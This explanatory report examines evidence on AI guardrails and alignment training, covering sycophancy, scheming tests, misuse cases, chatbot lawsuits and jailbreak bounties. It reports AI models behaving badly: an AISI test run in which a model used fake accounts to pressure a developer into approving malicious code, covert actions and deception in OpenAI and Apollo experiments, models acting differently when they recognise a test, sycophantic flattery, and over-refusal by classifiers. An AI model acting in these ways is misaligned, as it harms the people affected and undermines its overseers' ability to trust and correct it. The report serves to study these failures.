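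Language models don't have useful reaction times, so Bai and colleagues asked models to make the pairings directly. In the version that *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes, the model gets two names, such as John and Sara, and has to match them with words from a list that includes "professional", "baby" and "kitchen". One way to score this is to add the share of John's words that concern work to the share of Sara's that concern home, then subtract 1. A model that ignored gender would score about 0, while one that gave John seven work words and one home word, and Sara the reverse, would score 0.875 + 0.875 − 1 = 0.75.

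Most of the models that passed explicit bias tests still made stereotyped associations about race, gender and other categories. Bai and colleagues also looked for these stereotypes in the models' decisions about people, which are a better guide to possible harm.

How much the word test reveals about prejudice is debatable. A list that mixes "kitchen" with "professional" strongly suggests sorting by stereotype, and a model can know a stereotype without acting on it. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that psychologists have long disagreed about what the human version measures. Much simpler programs, which only count which words occur together, produce similar associations. The test may therefore detect patterns in the language that models learn from. If so, those patterns would be hard to remove without making the model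 worse at understanding text.

The same paper reports, in its title, that reasoning before answering reduces this bias selectively. This is relevant to current proprietary models, many of which reason before they answer. *Could you be wrong* describes a related effect, in which ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its own associations when the researcher asked whether it could be wrong. The model evidently had the knowledge to avoid the stereotype but had not applied it unprompted.

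Training against explicit bias doesn't reliably supply that step. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that explicit and implicit bias often diverge, and that methods for reducing explicit bias may not affect implicit bias. All these studies came out before Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the size of the gap in those models is unknown, and the figures for GPT-3.5 may not apply to them.

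### The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user. A sycophantic model may flatter the user, encourage an impulsive decision or confirm an unfounded fear. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

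OpenAI already had a rule against this behaviour. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that its document on how its models should behave has a section on sycophancy. He was concerned that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a preliminary explanation. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

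Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that the main signal gives a candid answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6, while users give them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on users' ratings, the rewards are:

candid: 0.9(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

The candid answer gets a higher reward as long as w is below 3/7 (about 43%). Above that, training favours flattery, even though nobody has changed the main signal or decided that flattery is good. In this case, a balance between rewards had suppressed the tendency, which returned when the balance shifted.

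OpenAI ran before-and-after tests on the update, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. The tests that could block a launch mainly covered direct harm by malicious users, and a model that agrees too readily with a distressed person would pass them.

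OpenAI then added sycophancy to its launch tests and said it would treat such problems as reasons to block a release. It trained GPT-5 directly against the behaviour and reported the results in the model's safety document in August 2025. On a fixed set of prompts resembling real use, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast version. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

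The trials with real users are more convincing evidence, because users asked whatever they liked and their messages gave the model few signs that it was being tested. However, OpenAI defined and measured sycophancy itself, and it had used the same kind of score as a reward in training. A model trained this way could learn to leave out the compliments that a grader notices most easily while still accepting users' false claims. The figures also describe a model more than a year old, and the events of April 2025 are a good reason to measure sycophancy again after every update.

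### Deception before and after training

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published an experiment on "scheming", in which a model pretends to follow its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. Nobody can observe a model's aims directly, so they measured covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task.

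Researchers trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of rules and reason about them before acting. The first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations, and to refuse and raise the problem openly if it can't follow the rules. OpenAI had already used this training method, called deliberative alignment, for its safety policies.

The team tested whether the training carried over to new situations by running the models in more than 180 environments that other researchers had built independently with different methods. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Both rates fell about thirtyfold, though OpenAI adds that rare but serious failures remained.

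A second test used conversations that resemble ordinary ChatGPT use, where a model might claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't. The training cut deception there by more than half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two tests use different methods, and OpenAI warns against comparing their results directly, but the improvement was much smaller in the setting closest to everyday use.

The training may also lead the model to abandon harmless work. One rule requires it to assume a violation whenever it is uncertain, and another requires it to refuse if it can't comply. Those rules are reasonable for a model that might deceive its operators, but OpenAI's post doesn't report how often they interrupt harmless work.

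### When a model recognises the test

The main difficulty in interpreting these results is that a model may behave well because it recognises a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research could examine this because they had access to the models' reasoning, which sometimes included statements that the situation looked like an evaluation. Covert actions became more common when they removed these statements and less common when they inserted them, which shows that recognising a test directly affected behaviour. The models also recognised tests more often after the training against scheming, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

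How much of it could recognition explain? Let a be the share of runs in which the model recognises a test, c₁ its rate of covert action in those runs, and c₀ its rate in the others. The overall rate is:

c = a × c₁ + (1 − a) × c₀

If o3 recognised 20% of the tests before training and never acted covertly in those, an overall covert action rate of 13% would imply a rate of about 16% in the rest. A change in recognition alone could then explain the whole drop to 0.4% only if o3 recognised about 97.5% of the tests after training.

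That seems unlikely, but it would be a serious mistake to dismiss it. In that scenario, the trained model would still act covertly about 16% of the time in real work, where there is no test to recognise. If the improvement were entirely genuine, the rate would be about 0.4%. The test score is compatible with both rates. The smaller improvement in ordinary conversations suggests that the real rate is somewhere between the two, although it could also reflect a different kind of deception that is harder to train away.

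More tests of the same kind won't settle the matter, because ordinary training to make models more capable also made them more likely to recognise tests. OpenAI expects the problem to grow. Reading a model's reasoning helps only while that reasoning is legible and honest, and a model can presumably recognise a test without writing that it has. OpenAI and other researchers therefore advise companies not to train models in ways that teach them to disguise their reasoning.

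### An evaluation that affected real people

An incident at AISI shows that the dispute has practical consequences. The institute was testing Claude Mythos 5, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability Kimi K3.1 Pro later matched. The testers gave the model internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

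Nine out of 43 runs is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate for this task could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. AISI tested the model without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally available models, so the figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary customers would encounter this behaviour. But those safeguards are mainly meant to stop people from misusing the model. In this test, the model deceived a developer without being asked to, and its training didn't prevent this.

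Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer ones behaved better. They disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from greater awareness of being evaluated. The 2025 experiment left the same question open, but this time one of the models had already caused harm outside the test.

A model that thinks it is being tested could also behave worse. If it concludes that everything is part of an exercise, it may treat a real person as a character. To learn how its model behaves in real work, a company therefore needs evidence from real work, such as monitoring records, as well as better tests.

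Anthropic's account of incidents like this has changed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes the company's letter to Congress about cases in which Claude had hacked outsiders in a list of criticisms of the company. In the letter, Anthropic called the cases "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, but it later retreated from that explanation. Misconfiguration explains how the model could reach real systems, but not why it went beyond its task once it had.

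### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Its reasons include that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely given the company's tests, and that monitoring would probably limit the damage. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

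METR reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

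A simple formula shows why the reason matters as much as the conclusion:

P(harm) = P(the model tries) × P(it succeeds if it tries)

Suppose tests can show only that a model would attempt something harmful in fewer than 1 in 100 situations, and suppose 1 in 10,000 attempts would succeed. The probability of harm is then below one in a million per situation. If its successor succeeds in 1 in 10 attempts and the tests are no better, the limit rises to one in a thousand, even though the successor doesn't attempt harm more often. Safety that depends on limited capability has to be reassessed for every stronger model, whereas good evidence about what a model tries to do might remain useful for longer.

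Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication or remove passages. It removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions in response to its comments. Their criticism is more credible because it appeared under those terms, but their agreement that the risk was low still depends on evidence that Anthropic selected.

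The before-and-after evidence varies a good deal in quality. Most of it comes from short tests, which can miss safeguards that weaken over a long conversation. The confidence ratings below concern whether the change would hold outside the test:

| Behaviour | Test | Change after training | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Token-by-token comparison of Llama 2 and Gemma with their base versions | Suppressed, mainly in the opening words | High for these models, low for current proprietary ones |
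| Overt racial stereotypes | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 describe a named group | Weaker and more positive | Moderate, since the models differ in other ways |
| Covert racial stereotypes | The same models judge speakers by dialect | No visible improvement | Moderate for these models, low for those of 2026 |
| Stereotyped associations | Models match names with words | Still present in models that pass explicit tests | Moderate, but the link to real decisions is less certain |
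| Sycophancy | Fixed prompts and early trials with real users, GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Score down from 0.145 to 0.052, and 69–75% fewer cases in real use | Moderate, since OpenAI defined and graded it |
| Covert actions | More than 180 test environments, o3 and o4-mini | From 13% to 0.4%, and from 8.7% to 0.3% | Low to moderate, because the models may recognise tests |
| Deception in ordinary chats | Conversations resembling real ChatGPT use | From 31.4% to 14.2% | Moderate |

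## Records of real use: misuse and users in distress

Records of real use avoid the main weakness of tests, which is that a model may behave better when it is being tested. But companies hold nearly all of these records and publish only part of what they notice. Lawsuits reveal documents that a company might have kept private, though the lawyers on each side choose which ones to quote.

### An espionage campaign in 2025

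In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking operation against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

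Claude's training to refuse such work was the safeguard that failed. The operators misled the model about the purpose, and it assessed each task without the context that would have revealed an attack. Monitoring eventually detected the operation because it went on for so long. Anthropic then spent ten days investigating its extent, banning accounts as it found them and warning the affected organisations.

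Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate the delay. It was long enough for some intrusions to succeed, and Anthropic saw signs that the group had passed its access to other teams, which banning an account doesn't undo.

Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. These mistakes probably slowed the campaign, but a provider can't count on them as protection, because better models will make fewer of them.

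Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a similar failure involving fraud. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played many of the people users met. Over two weeks in April, at least 25,000 people exchanged messages with more than 4,700 invented personas. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning, including when a user had disclosed a serious illness, but continued rather than refusing.

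### Five biology cases

The same report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could also help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic withholds the scientists' names and doesn't claim that any of them intended harm.

In the first case, in May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier worked as intended and blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed project was to make the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity better. The application looked like civilian science, but a military institute was going to do the work. Investigators traced the request to a service that gave access to Claude to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

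Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The chikungunya project continued, and Claude later helped edit some of its research documents. The service sent a competitor's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse. The classifier had therefore restricted Claude's answers on this subject without stopping the research.

In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this work, so the researcher used two of the company's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that these models gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design. That is plausible given their abilities, but Anthropic is assessing its own models and would rather they had not helped.

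The classifier let the other three projects through because its rules allowed them. Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The application focused on weakening the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it. Another researcher built a catalogue of venom components, some of which act on targets involved in paralysis, and a program for designing new ones. The stated aim was to find painkillers and antidepressants. The last researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to describe them vaguely in progress reports.

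| Case | What stopped or limited it | What let it through | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, 2025 | Monitoring | Trained refusals | After a handful of intrusions |
| Chikungunya grant | Biology classifier | Regional limits and account bans | Blocked immediately, but the operator returned within days |
| Bird flu | Classifiers on stronger models | Regional limits and weaker guardrails on older models | After several weeks |
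| Orthopoxvirus grant | Investigation of the account | Regional limits and the classifier's rules | After Claude had drafted the whole application |
| Venoms and toxins | Bans for using Claude from unsupported regions | The classifier's rules | After much of the work |

The venom project raises the same problem as the pharmacology student's question, on a much larger scale. Anthropic says the classifier allowed it by design, because the classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A stricter classifier would have blocked the project along with a lot of legitimate drug research. The company concludes that a classifier can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm in such fields, and that it needs to know who the user is. Glukhov and colleagues reached the same limit from theory, although Anthropic is also arguing for identity checks and data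 retention that it already wanted.

It is unclear whether these bans stopped misuse or were false positives, because Anthropic couldn't determine whether the research was legitimate, Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic banned the researchers for breaking its regional rules, which it could establish without deciding what the research was for. If all five projects were legitimate, the chikungunya block was a false positive, or at least a use of the safety margin. A search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

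### Misuse that nobody records

Five published cases could be nearly all of the dangerous biology on Claude or a tiny part of it. Let N be the number of real cases, d the share that a provider detects and s the share of detected cases that it publishes. The number in the report is then:

R = N × d × s

If Anthropic's report contains five cases, there could have been ten real ones, of which it detected half and published all of those, or 1,000, of which it detected 5% and published a tenth of those. A longer report next year could mean more misuse, better detection or greater openness, and we can't tell which from the number of published cases alone. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose notable and novel cases, not typical ones.

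OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) also covers only the misuse that the company detected. It counts more than 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted and reported since February 2024. OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, so a guardrail that blocked all discussion of scams would turn away more potential victims than fraudsters.

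Companies could estimate some of the misuse they miss with the method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose a classifier finds 40 cases of misuse and investigators, working separately, find 30, with six cases on both lists. The classifier caught six of the investigators' 30 cases, which suggests that it catches about 20% of all misuse. Its 40 cases would then be 20% of a total of about 200, of which the two methods together found 64. This estimate assumes that the methods are independent. A skilled group that evades one is probably better at evading the other too, so the true total is probably higher.

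Deterred misuse is even harder to measure, because someone who expects a refusal and never tries leaves no record. Someone who switches to another company's model appears only in that company's records, if at all. An empty misuse report could therefore mean either that the provider deterred everyone or that it detected nothing.

Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in these investigations, except for one case of distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Their stronger safeguards may be the reason. But Claude Fable 5 was available for only about the last three of the nine months, and the count excludes any undetected misuse.

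### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had been using ChatGPT since September 2024, first for homework and later to talk about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by* (2025) lists claims of wrongful death, product liability and negligence.

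The parents amended the complaint that October (MLex, *OpenAI, Altman face amended California complaint over suicide*, 2025). The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thinking, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods. It also alleges that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline without stopping it. According to the original suit, OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

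The amended complaint also describes how the guardrail changed. In 2022, it alleges, ChatGPT refused outright when users asked about self-harm. In May 2024, days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI instructed the model to give such users a space to feel heard and not to end the conversation. In February 2025, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of forbidden content and asked for extra care instead. The family says Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, and that OpenAI made the changes to keep people engaged.

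A court can check the wording and dates of the rules fairly easily. The motive is harder to establish, because a company could also tell a model to stay in the conversation out of concern that a refusal would leave a suicidal person alone. Adam's use rose after the February change, but this doesn't establish that the change caused the rise, since his distress was growing over the same months.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a filing that November, it said that Adam had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). According to the lawsuit, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. Both counts could be right, which would make about one referral for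 every 13 mentions. Neither shows what ChatGPT wrote in the messages that mattered most, and referrals elsewhere would not make up for a dangerous answer.

No trial has tested these claims, and the litigation could last for years. In the order *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a San Francisco judge joined the Raine case with 11 others in February and paused them all until a trial judge took over. OpenAI had supported this, and the Raines had opposed it. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits by July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50.

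On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI separately, mainly alleging that it had claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, and four more people or families filed suits that their lawyers expect to join the Californian proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued in June. These are also allegations, and many repeat one another, so their number is weak evidence that they are true.

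### What OpenAI admitted and changed

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), in which it admitted that its safeguards work best in short conversations and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes the company's example, in which ChatGPT correctly suggests a hotline at first but gives an answer that breaks the rules many messages later. OpenAI was describing ChatGPT in general and did not admit that this happened in Adam Raine's conversations, but its statement makes the family's account more credible.

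Within weeks, on 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced parental controls and said it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). By the end of the month it was testing a system that switched models for individual messages. Responding to complaints from GPT-4o users, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Users who didn't ask might have noticed only that the chatbot's manner changed mid-conversation.

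On 14 October, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He acknowledged that this had made it less useful or enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He said OpenAI had now mitigated the serious problems and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. He also promised verified adults access to erotica from December, but OpenAI later postponed this.

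OpenAI can apply looser rules to adults only if it can tell who is an adult. In *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), it described a plan to predict whether each user is under 18, and it began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. This works somewhat like trusted access, with age in place of profession. Adults misclassified as teenagers get the stricter rules until they prove their age, while teenagers misclassified as adults lose the extra protection. Age is also an imperfect guide to risk, since several of the lawsuits concern adults.

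Chief executives rarely say, as Altman did, that their company's guardrails have been too strict for many users. But his remark doesn't measure over-restriction, and neither do OpenAI's figures from the same month. They show how often ChatGPT answered badly in sensitive conversations, not how often it was needlessly cautious in harmless ones.

### How common such conversations are

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users are in more than one group. OpenAI had claimed more than 700 million weekly users that August, so 0.15% would be over a million people a week.

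OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these numbers a lot. Suppose 0.10% of users have suicidal plans, and a detector finds 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.07% of everybody else. It would flag 0.15% of all users, and almost half of those flags would be wrong. If the true share were 0.30%, a detector that found only half of the people at risk and had no false alarms would also flag 0.15%. The figure is therefore good evidence that many users have suicidal plans, but poor evidence of whether there are half a million or two million of them.

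On 3 October, OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model to handle these conversations better, with advice from more than 170 clinicians. It used three kinds of evidence to measure the change:

| Subject | Fall in undesired answers in real use | Fall according to clinicians | Desired answers in an automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar problems | 65% | 39% | 27% before, 92% after |
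| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% before, 97% after |

An undesired answer is one that doesn't fully follow OpenAI's written guidelines, which clinicians reviewed. OpenAI doesn't say how common these answers were in real use before the reduction, so the reader can't tell how many remain. If one in ten of a million people at risk had been getting such an answer each week, a 65% fall would leave 35,000 people still getting one. Altman's claim that OpenAI had mitigated the serious problems may fairly describe its progress, but about a third of the failures on suicide remained.

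The clinicians judged more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations and saw a smaller improvement than the automated graders did. In the automated test on psychosis and mania, undesired answers fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while the clinicians saw a drop of 39%. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated test compared it with an earlier GPT-5. This difference would explain the whole gap only if the earlier GPT-5 gave more than five times as many undesired answers as GPT-4o. Differences in the test conversations may account for some of the gap, but the automated graders probably also accepted answers that clinicians would have rejected.

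The clinicians didn't always agree with one another either. Two of them reached the same verdict on an answer 71–77% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, and Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, removes it:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

If the clinicians called half of the answers desirable, chance would produce 50% agreement and κ would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they called 80% desirable, chance would produce 68% agreement and κ would be only 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI describes the agreement as fair. Disagreement on this scale limits how precisely anyone can measure safety here, because an answer's rating depends partly on which clinician reads it.

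### Risk that builds up over time

In the same October post, OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. That would have nearly solved the problem it had admitted in August.

Its figures from the following May suggest that the problem was larger. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that new training improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. Since a success rate can't exceed 100%, a 50% improvement means that the model had previously responded safely at most two-thirds of the time, or at most half if OpenAI meant percentage points. The May test was probably harder than October's because it concentrated on cases in which the risk becomes clear only gradually. The May results also show how much a figure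 like 95% depends on which long conversations a company tests.

OpenAI also addressed cases where signs of risk are spread across separate conversations. A person may mention suicidal thoughts on Monday and ask a harmless-looking question on Wednesday, and a model with access only to the second conversation has no evidence of the risk. A separate model now writes short notes about serious safety concerns, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time. With these notes, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

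A mistaken note could make ChatGPT overly cautious with a harmless user for days. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so factual errors were the more common weakness. OpenAI also tested whether the notes made answers worse for ordinary users, who had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without them. This is a useful test of over-restriction, but most everyday chats would never involve a note. The notes are most likely to disadvantage novelists, nurses and bereaved relatives who often write about suicide.

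### When a refusal does harm

A study by the research organisation RAND, *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (McBain and colleagues, 2025), tested both errors on the same subject. The researchers wrote 30 questions about suicide and had 13 clinicians rate how dangerous a direct answer to each could be. The researchers then put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, which gave 9,000 answers.

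ChatGPT and Claude directly answered every question that the clinicians had rated as very low risk and none that they had rated as very high risk. Both models made little distinction between the levels in between, and often directly answered high-risk questions. Gemini was far less likely to answer any question about suicide and sometimes declined even to give basic statistics, which a student or a journalist might need.

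The clinicians rated the questions, not the quality of the answers, so a direct answer in this study isn't necessarily bad and might include a crisis line and a kind word. The study also asked each question on its own, whereas the lawsuits concern people who had talked to ChatGPT for months. The models are now old, but the study remains useful because it used clinicians' judgement to identify both dangerous answers and needless refusals.

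The blocking threshold needs a change for users in distress. In the earlier formula, refusing a harmful request costs nothing. Refusing a person in crisis may do harm, because they may take it as one more rejection and stop looking for help. Let p be the probability that the user is at risk, B the harm that an answer would do to such a person, R the harm that a flat refusal would do to them, and C the cost of refusing someone who isn't at risk. A flat refusal is better than an answer when pB > pR + (1 − p)C. If B is greater than R, this gives:

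p > C / (C + B − R)

A guardrail that reacts to the word "suicide" treats a question about methods the same as a question about where to find help, although the two call for different responses. For a question about methods, B is very large. With B = 1,000, R = 200 and C = 1, the provider should refuse when p exceeds about 0.12%, even though refusing also does some harm. Answering a question about where to find help does practically no harm, so B is smaller than R and refusing is wrong at any value of p.

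No good estimate of R exists. Kireyev's study measured whether users send another message after a refusal, which is weak evidence of how a suicidal person feels when they close the window. Lawsuits don't help, because they tend to involve harmful conversations rather than harmful refusals. A family may find a long and disturbing conversation on a phone and take it to a lawyer, but someone who got a one-line refusal and gave up leaves almost nothing to find. Around a million people at risk use ChatGPT each week. Some would die whatever it answered, and others may be alive partly because it answered well, but we can't work out the size of either group from the number of lawsuits.

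With a safe completion, ChatGPT can withhold information about methods and still respond warmly, ask whether the person is safe and help them contact somebody. In a short conversation, this is very likely better than the outright refusal that the Raines' complaint describes as the safer rule. The advantage is less clear over thousands of messages, because each message is another chance for the safeguards to fail, and a person who feels understood by a chatbot may put off talking to anyone else. If a model can't stay reliable for that long, it should urge the person to seek human help early and repeatedly, even if this makes it seem less sympathetic.

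## A case in full: Claude Fable 5, June to November 2026

Anthropic revised Claude Fable 5's guardrails repeatedly between June and November 2026 and published its reasons. It tightened them after the US government intervened and loosened them after users complained about blocked work. Outsiders could therefore follow the changes, whereas they usually see a company's guardrails only at a single moment, through one test or lawsuit.

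### A launch with most of biology blocked

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5. They are the same model, but Anthropic lifted some of the guardrails on Mythos 5 and offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. In April it had restricted an earlier model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, to such organisations because its safeguards weren't yet strong enough for a general release.

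Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to distill the model. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request went to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and the user saw a notice. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for both models, a flagged request through the main programming interface returned a refusal unless the developer had set up a fallback. If the classifiers flagged a harmless question by mistake, the user could therefore get a weaker answer in Anthropic's apps and no answer in another company's product.

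The security classifiers covered dual-use tasks as well as attacks. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic blocked most requests of any kind. With earlier models it had blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons, but it was no longer certain that this was enough. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. It did better than programs built for protein work, although nobody had trained it for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

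Those reasons concern skilled teams, possibly working for states, more than novices. A skilled team's questions look like professional research, so a classifier has to block such research to hinder the team. Anthropic's protein designers estimated that Mythos 5 sped up parts of their work about tenfold. This is a company's assessment of its own product, but it suggests how much a drug researcher could lose when Opus 4.8 answers instead.

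At launch, Anthropic put fallbacks at fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure is an upper limit on the share of sessions that the guardrails disrupted by mistake.

According to the system card, Fable 5 with its classifiers active refused only 0.01% of harmless prompts about sensitive subjects through the programming interface and 0.49% on Claude.ai. Anthropic blocked most of biology that same week, so these figures alone give a misleading picture of over-refusal. The prompts cover 16 areas of the company's usage policy, such as violence, and may include little ordinary laboratory science. The test also probably didn't count an answer from Opus 4.8 as a refusal.

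### The attack tests behind the launch

At launch, Anthropic announced that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. The system card adds that in the public contest, which accounts for those hours, participants attacked Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. Only a smaller private contest used Fable 5 itself. All these tests concerned cybersecurity:

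| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on a single task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one attack, about five more on another method | One difficult task completed, no universal jailbreak |
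| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, partial progress on long tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed |

The last test allows the clearest comparison between models. The same automated attacker completed 57% of the tasks on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7, both with their default safeguards. The fall from 57% to 5% is too large to dismiss, although an unfamiliar attacker might do better, because Anthropic built both the attacker and the safeguards and had trained the classifiers on attacks from similar internal systems.

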